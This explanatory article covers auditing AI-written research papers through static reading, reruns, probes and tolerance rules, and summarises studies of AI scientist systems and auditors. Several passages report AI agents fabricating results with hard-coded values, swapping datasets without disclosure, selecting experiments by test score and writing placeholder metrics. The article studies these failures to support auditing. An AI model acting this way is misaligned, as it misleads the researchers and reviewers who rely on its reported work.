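# Auditing AI-generated research by running its code

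## What an auditor can do besides read

An AI scientist system is a program that carries out a research project with little or no human help. It picks a question, writes and runs the code for the experiments, and writes a paper on the results. These systems are built on large language models, which generate text and code, and some of their papers have passed peer review at machine-learning workshops. Checking such a paper properly takes a person a lot of time, so researchers have begun using other AI systems to do it.

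An *auditor* is an AI system that checks finished research and reports flaws in it. A *static auditor* only reads the paper, the code or the logs. An *executing auditor* can also run commands on the research code. Running the code takes computing time, and nobody has vetted that code, so it matters how many more flaws an executing auditor finds.

### What an AI scientist system delivers

Besides the paper, the system leaves behind a *repository* of experiment code, data, configuration files and logs (the settings, scores and error messages a program records as it runs). How much of the repository outsiders can see varies. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 runnable systems and found that 83% release code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator,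 and reusing it makes the program repeat the same "random" choices.

A paper can read well without describing what its code does, partly because the component that writes the text may never look at the code. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers by five systems. One system, AutoResearchClaw, generates code and paper in separate stages with no shared record, and its writing stage makes up algorithm names and describes methods from experiment metadata. Only 3 of its 15 papers describe the method the code implements. An automated reviewer still gave the 15 papers an average of 2.5 out of 4 for clarity, but 1.1 for soundness.

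*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, found such gaps in 21.2% of the numerical claims in 144 AI-written papers. (A *claim* is one checkable statement in a paper, such as a number in a table.) One paper in the audit by Meng and colleagues gives a score of 25.39 for a solution that actually scores 22.79, because the higher figure came from a different experiment in the same project. *Beyond fabrication*, by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), found that this kind of error was the usual one among 256 hand-labelled numerical claims from one benchmark of AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers there do exist in the system's files, but they belong to another experiment, metric or run.

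Agents also fabricate results. *PRBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on reproducing physics papers, documents agents that wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors, and then filled the output files with hard-coded values or fitted curves in the required format. Some AI-generated papers also omit changes made during the research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes a run in which the system Agent Laboratory replaced the dataset from its instructions with a synthetic one. Its logs record faster training or prototyping as the reason, but the paper it produced does not mention the swap.

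### Four levels of access

What an auditor can find depends on its access, which can be divided into four levels, each including the ones before it.

An auditor that has only the paper can check whether the paper is internally consistent: whether the abstract agrees with the tables, whether a percentage is possible given the sample size, and whether the conclusions follow from the printed results. The auditor has no evidence about the work that produced those results.

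*Reading the whole repository* gives the auditor the code and the records of past runs as well as the paper. The auditor can then compare the method section with the code and trace a value in a table back to a log. Searching the files for the reported number isn't enough to trace it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepts 87 to 95% of misattributed numbers, because those numbers do appear in the files, but in the wrong place. The logs themselves may also be false, since a system that writes its own outputs can fabricate them.

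A *rerun* means running the delivered code again, unchanged, and comparing its output with the reported result. This shows whether the code produces the reported number, but not whether the number means what the paper claims. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a number close to the reported one does not by itself show that anyone performed the intended experiment. If the code produces no output because a file is missing or the software no longer installs, the right verdict is *blocked*, meaning that the auditor could not test the claim, which may be true or false.

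A *probe* is a run of the code after a deliberate change, such as a new seed, shuffled labels, different data or another model. It shows how the result responds to the change, which is evidence about the claim behind the number. *FactReview* (2026), an AI reviewing system that executes code, probed the code of a paper on generating 3D city scenes from text instructions. The system kept the scene objects and the seed fixed and ran the code twice, with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district". Both runs produced textures, but the descriptions that reached the renderer were identical, so changing the instruction had no effect at that step.

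### One paper with four flaws

Suppose an AI scientist system writes a paper on predicting from a blood sample whether a patient will respond to a drug. The data cover 1,000 patients, half of them responders, with 10,000 gene-activity measurements (features) for each. The code keeps the 50 most informative features, trains a classifier on 800 patients and tests it on the other 200. Each of the paper's four claims has something wrong with it.

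- A bar chart shows 93.0% accuracy on patients from a second hospital. The plotting script contains 0.93 as a typed-in constant, and nothing in the repository loads data from a second hospital.
- A table gives 84.5% accuracy for a version that trains on half as many patients. The evaluation script prints 81.0%.
- The abstract gives 88.0% test accuracy for the main classifier. The code chooses the 50 features using all 1,000 patients and only then splits off the test patients.
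- A new training objective raises accuracy from 85.0% to 88.0%. The gain appears with seed 42 and with hardly any other seed.

| Flaw | Paper only | Repository | Rerun | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded accuracy | No sign | **Exposed** | Same bar again | Bar ignores any change to the model |
| Wrong table value | No sign | Exposed only if a log survives | **Exposed** | Nothing further needed |
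| Feature selection before the split | No sign | Visible in the order of two steps | 88.0% again | **Exposed** by shuffled labels |
| Gain with one seed | No error bars | One seed in the settings | Same gain again | **Exposed** by new seeds |

An auditor who opens the plotting script will see the hard-coded accuracy, but rerunning the script draws the same bar, which a naive auditor could take as confirmation. Chen and colleagues describe a subtler real case, a conference submission whose table gives a success rate of 85.5%. The evaluation script adds random noise to a base rate of 0.85, so a rerun would print something close to the reported value without measuring success.

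Reading the code alone won't reveal the wrong table value, because the code is correct. If the system kept the log of the original run, a careful auditor can find the actual result, 81.0%, without running anything. Otherwise, somebody has to run the script.

Choosing features before the split is an instance of *leakage*, in which information from the test data reaches the training process. Data from the test patients helped determine which features counted as informative, so those patients no longer represent new patients. The code is deterministic and computes what it claims to, so a rerun returns exactly 88.0%. To test for leakage, the auditor shuffles the responder labels at random across all 1,000 patients, so that no feature can carry information about the label, and runs the whole script again. A pipeline without leakage would score about 50%, and with 200 test patients its score would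 rarely fall outside 43 to 57% by chance.

A rough calculation explains why the leaky script scores around 75%. Among 10,000 features unrelated to the label, the 50 that correlate most strongly with it by chance across 1,000 patients have correlations averaging about 0.1 in size. Because the script includes the test patients when it computes these correlations, they also hold, on average, among the test patients. Each selected feature therefore separates the two groups by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the features are independent, adding up 50 of them separates the groups by 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and a cut halfway between the groups then classifies roughly three in four patients correctly. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that selecting features before validation can severely bias a score, and that a correctly computed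 score may still measure performance on an easier problem than the one being studied.

This probe works only if the auditor shuffles the labels before feature selection and the leak is large enough to detect. If the auditor shuffles afterwards, the 50 features no longer match the labels, so the score drops to chance and the leak stays hidden. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured how much leaky feature selection inflates a classifier's AUC, a score that runs from 50 points for guessing to 100 for a perfect ranking. The inflation was 4.94 points on one small dataset and negligible on another. With few features and many patients, shuffled labels may score near 50% even though the code is wrong, but an auditor that reads the order of the steps in the code would catch the error. Reading also locates the fault, while a high score on shuffled labels shows only that one exists.

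The remaining change is the new training objective, whose three-point gain on 200 test patients amounts to six people. The auditor runs both versions with ten new seeds and finds an average gain of 0.2 points, with individual seeds ranging from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 3.0. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats runs that differ only in their seed as the control condition of any comparison, because their spread shows how much results vary when nothing else does. In that study, the spread from training was roughly twice the usually quoted error bar, which covers only the luck of the test sample. The auditor can check the logs to see whether the system in the example tried many seeds and kept the best, or tried one and got lucky. Deliberately trying many seeds and keeping the best is called "seed hacking", which *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine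 Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) discusses after training one image classifier with 500 different seeds.

### How to score an auditor

To measure an auditor's accuracy, researchers need *ground truth*, an independent record of which items are flawed. They get it by planting flaws themselves or by having experts label the items.

| | Auditor flags it | Auditor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
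| Flawed claim | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound claim | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of real flaws that the auditor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real flaws, 16 of 22, or 73%. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound items that it flags, 6 of 80, or 7.5%. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 76% here, and it is low if either precision or recall is low.

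Precision depends on how common flaws are. If the same auditor checks 1,000 claims of which only 50 are flawed, with the same recall and false positive rate, it raises 40 correct flags and about 71 false ones, and its precision drops to 36%. Comparing precision across studies with different shares of flawed items is therefore risky.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing which flaws the auditor missed. Finding every fabrication in a paper by hand takes too much labour, so Chen and colleagues had human experts examine only the claims that their auditor flagged. They could therefore measure precision but not recall.

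### Why a rerun needs a tolerance

A rerun seldom returns exactly the reported number. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so a different seed gives a different model. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work in which fixing the seed and the other random components gave identical results on one machine but not on another. Different hardware and software versions round numbers at different points in a calculation.

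Changing machines can shift results much more than changing random seeds. *Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026) examines software that predicts how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Repeated runs on one machine with different seeds varied by a median of 0.04 kcal/mol, while moving to other machines shifted the scores by a median of 0.18 or 0.43, depending on the software installed there. Occasionally the score itself includes a measure that depends on hardware. Meng and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of score checking because its formula includes execution time.

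An auditor therefore needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference between the reported and rerun values that still counts as a match. In the example, the paper's table gives 84.5% and the script prints 81.0%, a difference of 4.1% of the reported value. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing machine-learning claims, applies a tolerance of 5% where a paper states none. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) also counts an error of up to 5% as reproduced. If the difference is measured as a share of the reported value, the wrong table value passes under both rules.

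Alternatively, an auditor can measure the noise first. Wang and colleagues had five people run each experiment independently, then accepted a value if it fell within about three standard deviations of the mean of those runs, or within 1% of the mean if that was wider. (The exact half-width is 2.78 × *s* × √1.2, where *s* is the standard deviation of the five runs, which gives a 95% prediction interval for one new run.) If five runs of the example script average 81.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the upper limit is 82.5% and the reported 84.5% fails. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the limit is about 85.6% and the same result passes.

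This interval is fairer than a flat 5% tolerance, but noisier experiments widen it, which makes it easier for a wrong number to fit. Wang and colleagues tried to verify 1,463 reported results. Of these, 1,029 fell inside their intervals, and another 183 ran but fell outside. For 328 of the 1,029 matches, the five runs spread over more than a tenth of the published value, so those matches are weak evidence.

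Tolerances can also be too strict. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), experts who examined SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, found tolerances so tight that they reject correct solutions. This is likely when samples are small. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), changing the outcome for a single record moved 30 of 90 fairness statistics on tabular data by more than a tolerance of 0.001. The paper recommends scaling the tolerance with the amount of data behind each statistic.

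For some results, no tolerance gives a useful verdict. *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations* (2026) describes a case with a true value δ, measurement noise with standard deviation σ, and faulty code that returns −δ. When δ equals σ, by its formulas, a relative tolerance of 5% of δ rejects about 96% of sound measurements, while an absolute tolerance of 5σ accepts nearly all of them but catches only about 0.1% of sign errors. Using the larger of the two tolerances gives 5σ again. In this situation, an auditor that compares one rerun with one reported number cannot tell correct code from faulty code and should report the claim as undecided.

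## Auditors that read without running: two measured studies

Two studies measured how many flaws an auditor can find without rerunning the code. Luo and colleagues compared an auditor's scores when it had only the paper with its scores when it also had the logs and code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, independent researcher Zhaohe Dong compared a model that reads without running code, automatic consistency checks, and re-execution on the same faulty results.

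### Four failure modes in two AI scientist systems

Luo and colleagues looked for four failure modes in two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

- Inappropriate benchmark selection means testing a method on the datasets where a good score comes easily.
- Data leakage is the kind of flaw that inflated the main classifier's score in the blood-sample example.
- Metric misuse means reporting the measure that flatters the result instead of the one that fits the question.
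- Post-hoc selection bias means running many experiments, looking at their test scores and reporting the best one.

To rule out memorised answers, the researchers invented a task in which the systems had to classify short sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, for example that a sequence must contain exactly three triangles and have a red symbol in fourth place. The researchers controlled the rule, the data and the difficulty, so they could build a separate experiment for each failure mode.

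The benchmark selection test used 20 datasets of rising difficulty, each listed under a random name with the best score so far, which was lower for harder datasets. Each system had to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers. Without the scores, 18.0% did, close to the 20% an even spread would give. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose any of the datasets, it took the first four on the list, although the order changed from run to run.

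In the leakage experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A score clearly above this ceiling means that the system either saw the test labels or tested on something else. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling in one of its 20 runs, by one point, and The AI Scientist v2 in five of its 20, with scores of up to 100%. These scores came from testing on a subset of the data or on synthetic data the systems had generated, not from seeing the test labels, and the systems' papers did not always disclose this.

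To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave each system a task with two equally valid accuracy scores, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They corrupted the test labels so that the two scores disagreed, then recorded which one each system reported. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including the ten where the corruption made it the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither and used its own measures instead. The researchers call these choices arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

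The clearest failure was post-hoc selection. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments, score them with an internal reward function and continue with the highest-scoring one. The researchers took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, then reversed only the test scores. A function that relied on training and validation scores would choose as before. In The AI Scientist v2, the function had picked the top experiment in 82.0% of 200 trials and the bottom one in none. After the reversal, it picked the original bottom experiment in 49.0% of trials and the original top one in 31.5%. In Agent Laboratory, the share for the top experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

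A reader of the resulting paper sees one good test score. The record of the other experiments is in the logs.

### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find these flaws. Their auditor was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025. They gave it a description of one failure mode and a list of what to look for, and asked for a yes or no with evidence. For each failure mode, they assembled 200 hand-labelled projects, half of them flawed. The two systems had produced few or no natural cases of leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers planted some. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

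| Failure mode | Paper only: recall | Paper only: false positive rate | With logs and code: recall | With logs and code: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged flawed and sound projects at nearly the same rate, so its flags carried almost no information. Its recall was only 2.7 points above its false positive rate, and guessing would give a gap of zero. When it could also read the logs and code, it widened the gap to 48.3 points without running any code.

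Leakage detection improved most. Given only the paper, the auditor flagged sound projects more often than leaky ones, which is unsurprising because papers seldom include the code that splits the data. For post-hoc selection, recall doubled while the false positive rate hardly changed, because the logs list experiments that the paper leaves out.

A false positive rate of 30% is still high. Half of the projects in the test were flawed. If only one in ten were, more than three-quarters of the auditor's flags would be false.

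Some features of the test probably flatter the auditor. A training set that contains the test set is easier to spot than the feature selection in the blood-sample example, and the prompt named the flaw to look for. On the other hand, the model is now old, and newer ones may read better. Luo and colleagues also report scores only for the paper alone and for everything together, so the figures do not separate the contribution of the logs from that of the code. (The team behind ReAgent, an auditing system that also runs code, later used the method as a baseline.)

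*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain. It sorts the failures of research agents into 45 patterns, which three experts marked in 50 runs. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5% of the marked patterns, while an agent with the code, logs, data files and reports found 80.7%. The agent's precision was also higher, at 85.4% against 70.2%. But the agent could also execute code and followed a detailed rubric, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the files.

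Access to the files is also associated with lower review scores. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers and reviewed each paper twice. First, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that sees only the manuscript, scored each paper on the 0-to-10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its workspace. They were told to compare every number in the tables with the results file, confirm that the logs showed real training runs, and check that the code implemented the method in the paper. Zhang and colleagues then inspected all the papers and files themselves.

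| Agent that wrote the papers | Manuscript only | With the workspace | Papers that conflict with their own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

On the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, at 5.42. This is weak evidence of their quality, because the same reviewer scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. When the reviewer could also see the workspace, scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Codex's papers conflicted least with their files and had the smallest drop. But Kimi Code's papers conflicted with their files more than twice as often as Claude Code's, and their scores fell by almost the same amount, so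 the drop is a crude measure of how much the reviewers found.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of access to the files, because the two reviews used different AI systems and different instructions, and the second set of instructions made a mismatch with the files grounds for rejection. The result in the last column is firmer because it is based on human inspection. A reader with the files could find a conflict in roughly three of every four Kimi Code papers without running anything.

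### Mismatches in published research

AI-written papers and planted flaws may differ from the mismatches in ordinary published work. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, along with 543 synthetic ones. In one real case, the paper describes a network layer that multiplies its input by one learned quantity and adds another. The paper doesn't mention that the code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1, which restricts what the layer can do.

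They define a discrepancy as a difference between paper and code that changes the method. The code may do something different from the paper, contain an important step that the paper omits, or lack a step that the paper describes. Ordinary bugs don't count, nor do default settings that a user can change to match the paper. The hard-coded accuracy in the blood-sample example is a discrepancy, because the code lacks the test on a second hospital. The wrong table value is not one, because the code matches the described method.

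Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models each paper together with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. Another model judged whether any item on the list matched the known discrepancy. The models' reports were mostly correct, but the two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found only 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The models did worst when the paper left something out, when the input was long, and when the paper was not in their training data. The median paper and repository together contain about 57,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), and more than a quarter exceed 100,000.

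This figure is probably generous because of how the researchers built the dataset. They started from 10,636 issues users had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and 171 published reproduction reports. They filtered the candidates by hand, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 confirm each one from the paper, the code and the original complaint, and checked by hand where the two models disagreed. This process excluded any mismatch that can't be confirmed from the paper and code. On the other hand, the 22 models received everything in one prompt, and an agent that opened files as needed might find more.

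Deliberately planted flaws are no easier to catch. When researchers tested frontier models and model-assisted people on sabotaged machine-learning code, neither group caught the flaws reliably, even when allowed to run experiments.

### Reading programs that hidden tests have judged

Dong's study uses programs whose correctness can be checked by running them. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python function for each of 540 short problems, twice. Each problem had visible tests, which the model saw, and hidden tests, which it did not. The 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective, and Dong drew 150 programs that passed both as the sound group. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read the problem, the visible tests and the program, and could mark any finding as serious enough to block the work.

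One reading blocked 10.7% of the defective programs. A language model can answer differently each time, so Dong had it read each program eight times and counted a program as flagged if any reading blocked it. Recall rose to 30.0% and the false positive rate to 16.0%. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall, so more readings would probably have found more defects. These defects are harder to find than average because the visible tests had already missed all of them.

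Recall moved a great deal with the setup, and the false positive rate usually moved with it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports these combinations:

| Programs | Auditor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code | GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code | The same, plus an instruction to look for what the visible tests don't cover | 60.9% | 36.7% |
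| General code | Three models, 20 readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| General code | A stronger model from the writer's own vendor, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| SciCode | GPT-5.6 Terra, whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| SciCode | GPT-5.6 Terra, one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The stronger model appears to be a much worse auditor mainly because it graded its findings as less serious. If findings of any severity count as flags, its recall is 59.1% and its false positive rate is 34.0%. Dong also ran it at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so repeated readings could add little.

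The SciCode rows cover 81 defective and 150 sound programs, each one step of a larger scientific problem. The auditor saw no tests. In the first version of the task, the prompt opened with the whole problem, and the auditor sometimes objected to sound code because a single step did not solve all of it. Recall was 87.7%, but the auditor also rejected two in three sound programs. Dong then rewrote the task around the step and left the programs byte-for-byte unchanged. Flags on sound code fell by almost half, and recall fell by about 15 points.

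Of the 110 defective general programs, 57 went undetected in all 20 readings by the three models. Two model raters judged that for 44 of those 57, the problem description doesn't determine the answer that the hidden tests expect. For example, a task might ask for the largest number in a list without saying what to return for an empty list. A program that returns zero would fail a hidden test that expects an error, but an auditor couldn't tell from the description that zero was wrong, even after running the program.

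An auditor can also flag a defective program without finding the defect. Dong kept the text of the findings for one of the readings. In that reading, the auditor raised at least one finding, serious or not, on nine defective programs, and it named the actual failure in five to seven of them, depending on the rater.

### Seventy-four faulty results, checked three ways

The part of the study closest to auditing research concerns reported results. Dong took 74 sound SciCode programs that return a single number or a short list and built a small research package around each one. Each package contains the program, its inputs, a script that runs it, the log of the run, a results file that cites lines in the log, and a one-paragraph report. Every number in the report has a note naming the source file and quoting the text it came from. Dong made two versions of each package, one clean and one with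 a planted fault.

Forty-nine packages had a reporting fault, meaning that their files disagree with each other. The value might be a thousand times too large, have the wrong sign, come from a different test case, be off by 5%, or have two digits swapped in the report. The other 25 were fabrications, in which a thousandfold or 5% error appears in the log, the results file and the report, so the files agree with each other but not with the program.

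| Check | 49 reporting faults | 25 fabrications | 74 clean packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | 49 flagged | 0 flagged | 0 flagged |
| Reading model, 4 readings | 49 flagged, with the provenance findings in its prompt | 23 flagged | 12 flagged |
| Re-execution | 70 of the 74 faults flagged in all | (see left) | 0 flagged |

The provenance checks are ordinary code and use no language model. For each number in the report, a check opens the cited file, finds the quoted text and compares the two values. If a program returns 1 but somebody writes 1000 into the log, the results file cites that line and gives 1000, the report repeats it, and every comparison succeeds. The checks caught every reporting fault but no fabrication, because none of them compares the log with what the program computes.

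The reading model caught 23 of the 25 fabrications by working out the answer itself. It read the code and the inputs and did the arithmetic in its own text, with no interpreter. One package reported a KL divergence of 1000, but the model calculated 1. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the calculation can be short enough to do by hand. With base-2 logarithms, it is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the possible outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome. For example, if the first distribution puts all its weight on one of two outcomes and the second splits its weight evenly, the sum is 1 × log₂(1/0.5), which is 1.

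The model's finding about the fault was sound in 21 of the 23 cases. In the other two, it miscalculated and happened to flag a package that was faulty anyway. For the reporting faults, its score is little evidence that it can find them itself, because its prompt already contained the provenance checks' findings.

Dong read the 12 flags on clean packages one by one and found that eight were correct, so the false positive rate is lower than the 16% that counting all 12 would give. Several reports stated that the program ran on the inputs in a particular file, when the inputs were written into the command itself. Others labelled a quantity as having no unit although the code documented one. In these eight cases the auditor had caught mistakes in the benchmark. The other four flags rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that wasn't there. An evaluation that counts every flag on a "clean"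 item as an error may be measuring how carefully the items were built.

Re-execution ran each program on its inputs and compared the output with the report. It caught 70 of the 74 planted faults, two fewer than the reading model, which was given the provenance findings. It never flagged a clean package, but the design guaranteed this, since Dong admitted a clean package only if it reproduced its reported value. This also ensured that every package would run, which is not certain for real repositories. The fabrications also suit this method because they alter the record of a run but not the program. A false number typed into the code, like the hard-coded accuracy in the blood-sample example, would pass.

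### How re-execution accepted four wrong numbers

Four of the faults passed re-execution because of the rule for comparing two numbers. Dong used `np.allclose`, a function in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python. With a reported value *a* and a rerun value *b*, it declares a match if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*b*|

where atol is an absolute tolerance, by default 10⁻⁸, and rtol is a relative tolerance, by default 10⁻⁵. For a list of numbers, every pair must pass.

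For values of ordinary size, the relative part of the limit dominates, and the rule is strict. If the program returns 2 and the report gives 2.1, the difference is 0.1 and the limit is about 0.00002, so the 5% error fails.

Near zero, the relative part becomes negligible and the limit stays at 10⁻⁸ however small the values are. Suppose the program returns 2 × 10⁻¹² and the report, because of a thousandfold error, gives 2 × 10⁻⁹. The difference, 1.998 × 10⁻⁹, is below 10⁻⁸, so the function treats the two numbers as a match.

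Solving the inequality for *b* gives the size below which each kind of error goes unnoticed. A thousandfold error passes if the true output is smaller than about 10⁻¹¹, a wrong sign if it is smaller than about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and a 5% error if it is smaller than about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Many physical quantities are that small in standard units. The charge of an electron is −1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and with its default settings `np.allclose` would accept zero, or a positive charge of the same size, as a match.

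Two of the four outputs in Dong's study were floating-point zeros, values that should be exactly zero but come out as a tiny residue because the computer rounds. Missing an error that multiplies such a residue by a thousand does little harm. Setting atol to zero would catch the error, but the auditor would also report mismatches in sound results, since a true zero might come out as 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on one machine and −1 × 10⁻¹⁷ on another. The right atol depends on the size of the quantity and on what difference would matter to a scientist, and a library default is set without either.

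An auditor can avoid this kind of miss with little effort because it comes from the comparison, not the run. The provenance checks avoided this problem and flagged all 49 reporting faults, including those involving small values.

### Where hand calculation stops

The reading model did well on fabricated results because the programs were short and the outputs were a few numbers. In a third experiment, which used more data, Dong cut four tables of physical measurements, such as the strength of concrete, into 280 pieces of 120 rows and planted a fault in half of them. A validator, a fixed set of rules written from each table's documentation, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty pieces and none of the clean ones. The reading model flagged 65 of the faulty pieces and 4 of the clean ones. Together they caught 112 of the faulty pieces.

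Most of what the model added came from knowing what the columns meant. In one table it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres. Dong had converted that one cell to a different unit, an error that no rule in the validator covered. But the model flagged none of the 20 pieces in which Dong had shuffled the target column among some of the rows, and none of the 20 with duplicated rows. Finding duplicates takes one line of code, whereas a reader has to compare 120 rows with one another. The validator also missed the shuffled targets, since each value is still plausible by itself and only its relation to the rest of the row is wrong.

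*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* concludes that a model that only reads is a useful second check when the material is small enough for it to take in all at once, but is no substitute for running the code. The study can't show how quickly the 23 out of 25 result would fall as programs grow. A reader can't work through a training run with millions of steps by hand, but might still notice that its reported result is implausible.

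The evidence has other weaknesses. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Claude agents designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the experiments under Dong's direction, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the auditors under test, reviewed the reports. No person rated anything. This matters most for the judgements about which findings were sound and which problem descriptions were incomplete, and less for the counts of flags, because Dong planted the faults and ordinary code recorded the verdicts. All of the results packages come from one benchmark and one program-writing model, and the fabrications are of only two kinds.

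Dong also reports that in one side experiment, the auditor read the wrong program in 384 readings because a script looked up programs by problem instead of by attempt. The study's automatic checks missed the error because they tested whether the code was identical across experimental conditions, and every condition showed the same wrong program. An agent caught the mistake when it noticed that a program on a rating sheet returned exactly the value that the hidden tests had supposedly rejected.

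## Agent-as-a-Judge: from scoring an answer to inspecting the workspace

The auditors in both studies read whatever the researchers put into their prompts. That works for short programs, but in a large repository an auditor has to find the relevant files itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that does this. Its judge checks machine-learning projects built by AI coding agents, one requirement at a time, and gathers evidence from the project's files before each verdict. The paper compares this judge with LLM-as-a-judge, in which a plain language model grades the same work without tools.

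### Tasks that come apart into requirements

Zhuge and colleagues wrote DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks. Each task has a user's request in plain language, a list of requirements and a few optional preferences. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, each judged as met or not met.

One task asks for a script that hides text in images. The agent must first set up the script by following a particular blog post, then save 1080p images in a results folder, and then make control images that hide the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before. In other tasks, one requirement can depend on several others. For example, a speech-emotion task asks for a chart of which emotions the model confuses, and that chart depends on the audio features, the model and the saved accuracy score. The researchers therefore report two percentages for each coding agent: the share of all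 requirements it met, and the share it met when a requirement counts only if everything it depends on is also met.

The requirements cover whether the agent carried out each step, not how good the result is. For example, the speech task requires the agent to save the recognition accuracy in a certain text file, but does not require the accuracy to be correct. Zhuge and colleagues left performance out on purpose because small, well-studied tasks are easy to overfit. This is a serious gap for auditing research, because the number in the file is usually the claim being audited.

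Three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using the language model GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 minutes. The researchers kept each agent's workspace (the files it left behind) and its *trajectory*, a step-by-step record of its reasoning, commands and the output of those commands.

Three of the paper's authors then marked every requirement separately. Each pair disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the verdicts, so the three debated the differences until they reached a consensus, which became the ground truth. They relied largely on reading the code. One evaluator's notes include "No need to run the code", another judged the code by eye without running any of it, and only the third describes running it. If a program looked right but would have crashed, most of the evaluators and the judge could make the same mistake, and that would count as agreement.

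### How the judge reaches a verdict

The final version of the judge has five modules. For each requirement it works roughly like this:

1. The graph module maps the project's files, its modules and the dependencies between them.
2. The locate module compares the requirement with the list of files and returns up to five paths.
3. The read module opens those files. It handles 33 formats, including code, images, video and documents.
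4. The retrieve module searches the trajectory for the latest steps that ran, loaded or saved those files, and extracts any errors or warnings.
5. The ask module gives the evidence and the requirement to a language model, which answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and justifies the answer with specific code, data or output.

For the accuracy requirement in the speech task, the judge would open the text file, look for the step where a script wrote it, and check whether that step ended in an error.

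None of these modules runs code. Zhuge and colleagues don't say so outright, but neither the modules nor the printed prompts give the judge any way to execute a command. The judge is a static auditor, though its retrieve module can read the record of what happened when the coding agent ran its own code.

One trajectory in the paper shows why it matters which files the judge opens. OpenHands was building an object detector and had to save its mAP, a standard accuracy score for detectors. At one point its evaluation script set mAP to 0.0, with a comment that the real calculation should go there, and then wrote that value to the results file. A judge will see the placeholder if it opens the script, but not if it only checks that the results file exists.

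### Agreement with the human evaluators

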